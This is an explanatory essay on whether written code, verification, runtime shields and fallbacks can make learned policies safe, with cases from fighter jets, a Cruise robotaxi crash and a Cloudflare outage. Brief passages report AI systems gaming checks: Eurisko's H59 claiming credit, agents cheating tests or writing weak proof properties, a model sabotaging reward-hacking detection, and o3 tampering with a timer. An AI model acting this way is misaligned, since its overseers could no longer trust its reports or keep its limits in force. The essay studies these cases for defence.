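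The hardest part of checking a learned policy is often writing the specification. ACAS Xu was easier to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, which an engineer can put straight into a formula. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can state formally that a camera-based network must always detect one. Verifiers instead prove that small changes in the pixels don't change the result, because that property can be stated formally. Hand-written image software would be hard to specify for the same reason. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the task, and designers tend to use learned policies for the tasks that are hardest to specify.

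### When a model writes the code

The comparison so far assumes that a person writes the code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to write and modify programs, tests each program automatically and keeps the best. Google used it to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. For each machine, the rule works out what share of the free processing power (*c*) and free memory (*m*) the job would take, and the machine with the highest score is preferred:

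score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job would take half of the processing power and half of the memory on one machine, which gives a score of −3. On another machine it would take half of the processing power but only a fifth of the memory, which gives a score of −3.6. The rule ranks the first machine higher because the second could be left with a lot of memory and too little processing power to use it. A reader can work this out from the rule's one line of code, even though no person wrote it.

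Google reported that AlphaEvolve's rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had also tried deep reinforcement learning, and chose AlphaEvolve's rule partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could understand it, debug it and predict what it would do. This is good evidence that readable code has practical value even when no person wrote it, since the rule came from an automated search for a high score. The same sort of search led to Eurisko's H59, which credited itself with other rules' discoveries, so engineers still need to read the code that a search produces.

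Written code loses much of its advantage over a network when nobody has time to read it, and most AI-written code is much longer than one line. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If an engineer contributed 50 lines a day in 2024, that would now be more than 2,250, and a reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need more than seven and a half hours to read them.

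In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests.

| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program in a million cases | 702 | 387 |
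| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average than the 1986 students' programs, even though the agents had no chance to fix code that failed the acceptance tests. But The Shape of Code notes that people in later experiments also had much lower error rates than those students. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

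The agents also shared mistakes. To check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, many drew the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues describe this error, the most common one, as a programming mistake, although they attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. When two programs in different programming languages had each failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases more than half the time.

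Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across every possible group of three programs. Generating two extra programs now takes little effort, so voting may be worthwhile even though it can't achieve the tiny failure rates that would follow if programs failed independently.

AI-written code can also do well when there is a strong outside check. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition, was written with Claude Code in two months. It settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The correct answers to many of the problems are unknown, so some mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

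### Are AI-written proofs making verified software cheaper?

A machine-checked proof becomes more attractive if nobody has time to read the code, and AI can help write the proof too. Vaughan (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, summarises a July 2026 paper of the same name by Tobias Philipp. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and the protocol that protects web traffic, while a person supervised but wrote no code. The agent had to satisfy an automatic prover, which checked 49,280 conditions. Supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verifying the software by hand would have.

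A reduction that large would have cut the work on seL4 from 20 person-years to between six months and a year of one person's time. The same reduction may not apply to seL4, because proving that a kernel does everything its specification says can be much harder than proving selected properties of a program. Still, the agent's software was about nine times the size of seL4, so AI is evidently making some kinds of verified software much less work to produce.

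According to Vaughan, the proofs nevertheless missed several critical defects. A prover checks only stated properties, and only in the code it covers. Amazon deals with part of this problem by combining proof with testing. For Cedar, its language for controlling who can access what, engineers proved properties of a simplified model and wrote the production code separately. They then ran millions of generated inputs through both and investigated every disagreement. This takes less work than proving the production code, but errors that no test input triggers can remain.

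When proofs are easy to produce, the choice of properties also matters more. An agent that cheats on coding tests would find it harder to cheat a sound prover, but if it also writes the properties, it could choose ones too weak to matter. Somebody has to read the properties and decide whether they are the right ones. Even specialists can get a short list wrong, as *Reluplex* did with one of its ten properties.

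## Do written limits make a learned policy safe?

Engineers who can't prove that a large learned policy is safe can put a small written program between the policy and the world, and check that program instead. The warehouse cart could drive however it had learned to, as long as a simple rule applied the brakes in time. Such limits have saved lives, but written limits and fallbacks have also injured a person and taken down a large part of the web.

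### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described one such design, Simplex, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified controller that performs less well. A switch lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover the system. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the complex controller's features. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose new flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

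A fast new sorting program may contain mistakes, but a checker can confirm that its output is in order and has the same items as the input. If either check fails, a slow, verified program can redo the sort. A moving machine is harder to protect this way because a collision can't be undone, so the switch to the verified program has to happen before the harm occurs.

The recoverable set contains every situation from which the simple controller could keep the system safe if it took over. The switching condition is met, and the simple controller takes over, whenever the complex controller could move the system out of that set before the next check.

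The cart's simple controller only brakes. Including its half-second reaction time, it stops from a speed of *v* within 0.5*v* + *v*²/4, or 2 metres at full speed. Suppose the switch checks ten times a second, and the learned controller can speed up by 1 metre per second every second. Before the next check, the cart could travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 metres per second. The switch must therefore brake whenever the distance to the pallet is less than:

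0.205 + 0.5 × 2.1 + 2.1²/4 = 2.36 metres

On a wet floor, which halves the braking, the same calculation gives 3.46 metres. If the engineers forget wet floors, this limit will fail just as the original braking rule did. If they assume the floor is always wet, the cart will stop more than a metre too early on the nineteen days in twenty when it's dry. Someone writing a limit still has to anticipate problems, as someone writing a whole strategy does, but only for one formula. If a person steps out a metre ahead, the cart is immediately outside the recoverable set and no switch can prevent a collision.

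A modest fallback can make a system much more reliable. If the learned controller needs rescuing once in 100 hours, one rescue in 10,000 fails, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the cart will crash about once in a million hours. But if the learned controller and the switch both use a camera system that mistakes a pallet for a shadow, neither will brake.

Sha was sceptical of relying on several different versions of a program instead. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the paper, Sha showed that dividing resources between versions can make a system either more or less reliable. A simple, reliable core matters more. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs support his scepticism, because they shared mistakes even though different students wrote them.

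### Shields computed from a rule and a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to learned policies. Its "shield" is a runtime monitor that a program computes from a written safety property and a model of the environment.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter each second, and 0 to 1 litre drains out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner tries to use as little energy as possible for heating, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

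The program treats this as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds the "winning region", which is the set of situations from which the controller can keep following the rules forever. This region is a recoverable set for the best possible controller. The shield allows an action only if every possible result stays inside the region. Opening the valve could add 6 litres over three seconds with nothing draining out, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The program derived this limit from the property and model that people wrote.

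The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe choices with safe ones. With replacement, the learner may never stop choosing unsafe actions, because the shield keeps correcting them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two things about their shields:

- If the environment does only what the model allows, the system never violates the property, either in training or in use, and always has at least one permitted action.
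- The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it would cover a neural network that nobody understands, but it holds only if the property is the right one, the model covers everything that can happen, and the shield receives correct inputs. If a broken valve let in 3 litres a second, a tank at 93 litres could overflow. The method also counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller. A shield built exactly this way would no longer block any action once it detected such a departure, so a real system would need another fallback.

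All four groups of experiments were simulations:

| Task | What the shield enforced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | No crashes and, in one world, no staying on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | No crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without any divers | No violations, and performance about the same as without a shield |
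| Water tank | The rules above | Found the best policy much sooner than without a shield |

These conditions were favourable. The grid-world models were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image. A shield for a real car would have to estimate pedestrians' positions with the same kind of perception software that can give the planner wrong information.

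Newer tools make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model of a simulated grid world with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. The shield uses probabilities, such as the chance that an agent on a slippery cliff will end up in lava, and the user sets a threshold. The tool can generate the model because the simulator's code contains all the rules of its world, but nobody has such code for a real street. Le Large and colleagues also tested their shared emergency check for driving planners only in simulation.

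### A system that takes over from fighter pilots

Fighter jets provide better evidence from the physical world, although the complex controller is a human pilot rather than a learned policy. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in late 2014. It is designed to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

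The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The computer then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

In 2022, the latest year with an official count, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, counts 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. It also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths in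 F-16s, but the laboratory also helped to develop it, and that figure is a claim about what the system could do, not a count.

Crediting the system with a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, though in some cases there is little doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres, then woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it. Pilots who black out this way are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist. A jet losing 500 feet a second would fall 6,000 feet in 12 seconds. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other.

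Even at 4,000 feet, a jet may have little room left to recover from a dive. At 300 metres per second in a 60-degree dive, it loses roughly 3,600 feet while a 5 g pull levels it out, on top of the height it loses while first rolling upright.

The designers limited nuisance activations mainly by making the system wait this long. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an earlier trigger would interrupt normal flying, and pilots might stop trusting the system or switch it off. Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, says the system must activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Pilots can also override it.

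The US Navy's Super Hornets have had a system that only warns the pilot, which doesn't help if the pilot is unconscious. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy said that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal crashes over the previous two decades. It will now begin installing Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

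Auto GCAS works under unusually favourable conditions. The ground doesn't move, the computer has a map of it, and pulling up is nearly always safe. Its success shows that a written limit can work very well under those conditions, but few of them hold on city streets.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) published an outside law firm's investigation, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

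The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. At that moment the car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour, 6.55 metres from the point of impact. Exponent calculated that it would have had to request braking by then to avoid her, so she was almost outside its recoverable set as soon as she landed. It began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

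The car came to a stop 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its collision protocol then had to select a response, based partly on which side of the car had been hit:

1. The software had an inaccurate estimate of the pedestrian's position and wrongly registered a side collision.
2. This triggered a pull-over to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position.
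4. The car drove forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and dragged the woman underneath it.

Cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and a check for mechanical faults classified this as a malfunction and triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

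The designers made the car's movement after a crash depend on an uncertain estimate of where the impact occurred. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but driving 20 feet is far worse than blocking a lane if a person might be underneath. Misjudging the point of impact was a perception error, while allowing the car to move without knowing where the person was is better described as a specification error. Better pedestrian recognition would not have fixed the specification error, because the protocol already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

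The fallback also depended on the car's estimate of where the pedestrian was, and that estimate was least reliable just after a violent collision. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 driverless cars and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar crash.

### Cloudflare's limit of 200 features

On 18 November 2025, a written limit around a learned model caused an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) described the outage as its worst since 2019.

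Cloudflare uses a learned model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists which traits of a request, called features, it should use. Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that it can respond quickly to new bots. The model used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for up to 200.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the file had depended on being able to read only one set of tables, and it now returned duplicate rows from another. The new file exceeded the limit of 200 features. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, enforced the limit, but its code didn't handle the resulting error, so the proxy crashed and visitors got error pages.

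Cloudflare was also running an older version of the proxy for some customers. That version kept working with the same bad file that stopped traffic in the newer one, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would therefore also have turned away many real visitors.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28. The database update was still in progress, so for a while the network sometimes received good files and sometimes bad ones. It repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They restored an earlier file at 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

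The learned model didn't cause Cloudflare's outage, and the 200-feature limit was reasonable. But when a file exceeded the limit, the proxy failed and blocked the traffic that the limit was supposed to help protect. The proxy could have rejected the new file and kept using the previous one, which was only minutes old. Slightly outdated bot scores would have done much less harm than an outage, and engineers eventually restored an earlier file by hand. Knight Capital's position limit had the opposite flaw, since it had no way to block orders.

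Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, add more ways to switch off features across its network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors.

### When there is no safe action to switch to

A limit can prevent a harm if somebody can state the harm in advance, the system can measure it in time, and a known safe action can avoid it. Earlier cases differ in which of these conditions they meet:

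| Danger | Can somebody state it in advance? | Can the system measure it in time? | Is there a safe action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter jet about to hit the ground | Yes | Yes, from its position and a map | Pull up |
| Knight's runaway orders | Yes | Yes, by comparing orders in and out | Stop sending orders |
| A pedestrian thrown in front of a car | Yes | Sometimes | Often none before impact; usually stay still afterwards |
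| A patient with undetected sepsis | Yes | Often not | None that suits every patient |
| Trading algorithms that learn not to compete | Only roughly | With difficulty | Unclear |

Stopping is the usual fallback for machines on the ground, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. If its flight computers reject a learned controller's command, another controller has to keep flying the aircraft in the same weather and with the same damage. A simple backup may not be good enough, as the Air France flight 447 accident showed.

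Stopping can also be safe for one system but dangerous when many stop at once, as trading firms did in the 2010 flash crash. A benefits office that stopped all payments whenever a fraud score looked wrong would leave families without money, while paying every claim instead would let fraud through.

Designers can sometimes create a safe action where none existed. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, works without a rule that distinguishes good deletions from bad ones. A delay can't help once an e-mail has reached its recipient or others have copied leaked data.

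A limit is even weaker when the harm is hard to define. "Never sabotage this code" is much harder to turn into a formula than "never let the tank overflow." When Anthropic's experimental model tried to sabotage software for detecting reward hacking, each command it used could have been an ordinary edit. A monitor might need another learned model to judge the edits, and that model could make mistakes too.

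Shielding also assumes that the learner can't change the shield or its inputs. That's reasonable for a water-tank controller, which can only open or close a valve, but less so for an agent that can write and run code. For example, o3 tampered with METR's timer. The limits on such an agent therefore need to run on a system it has no permission to alter.
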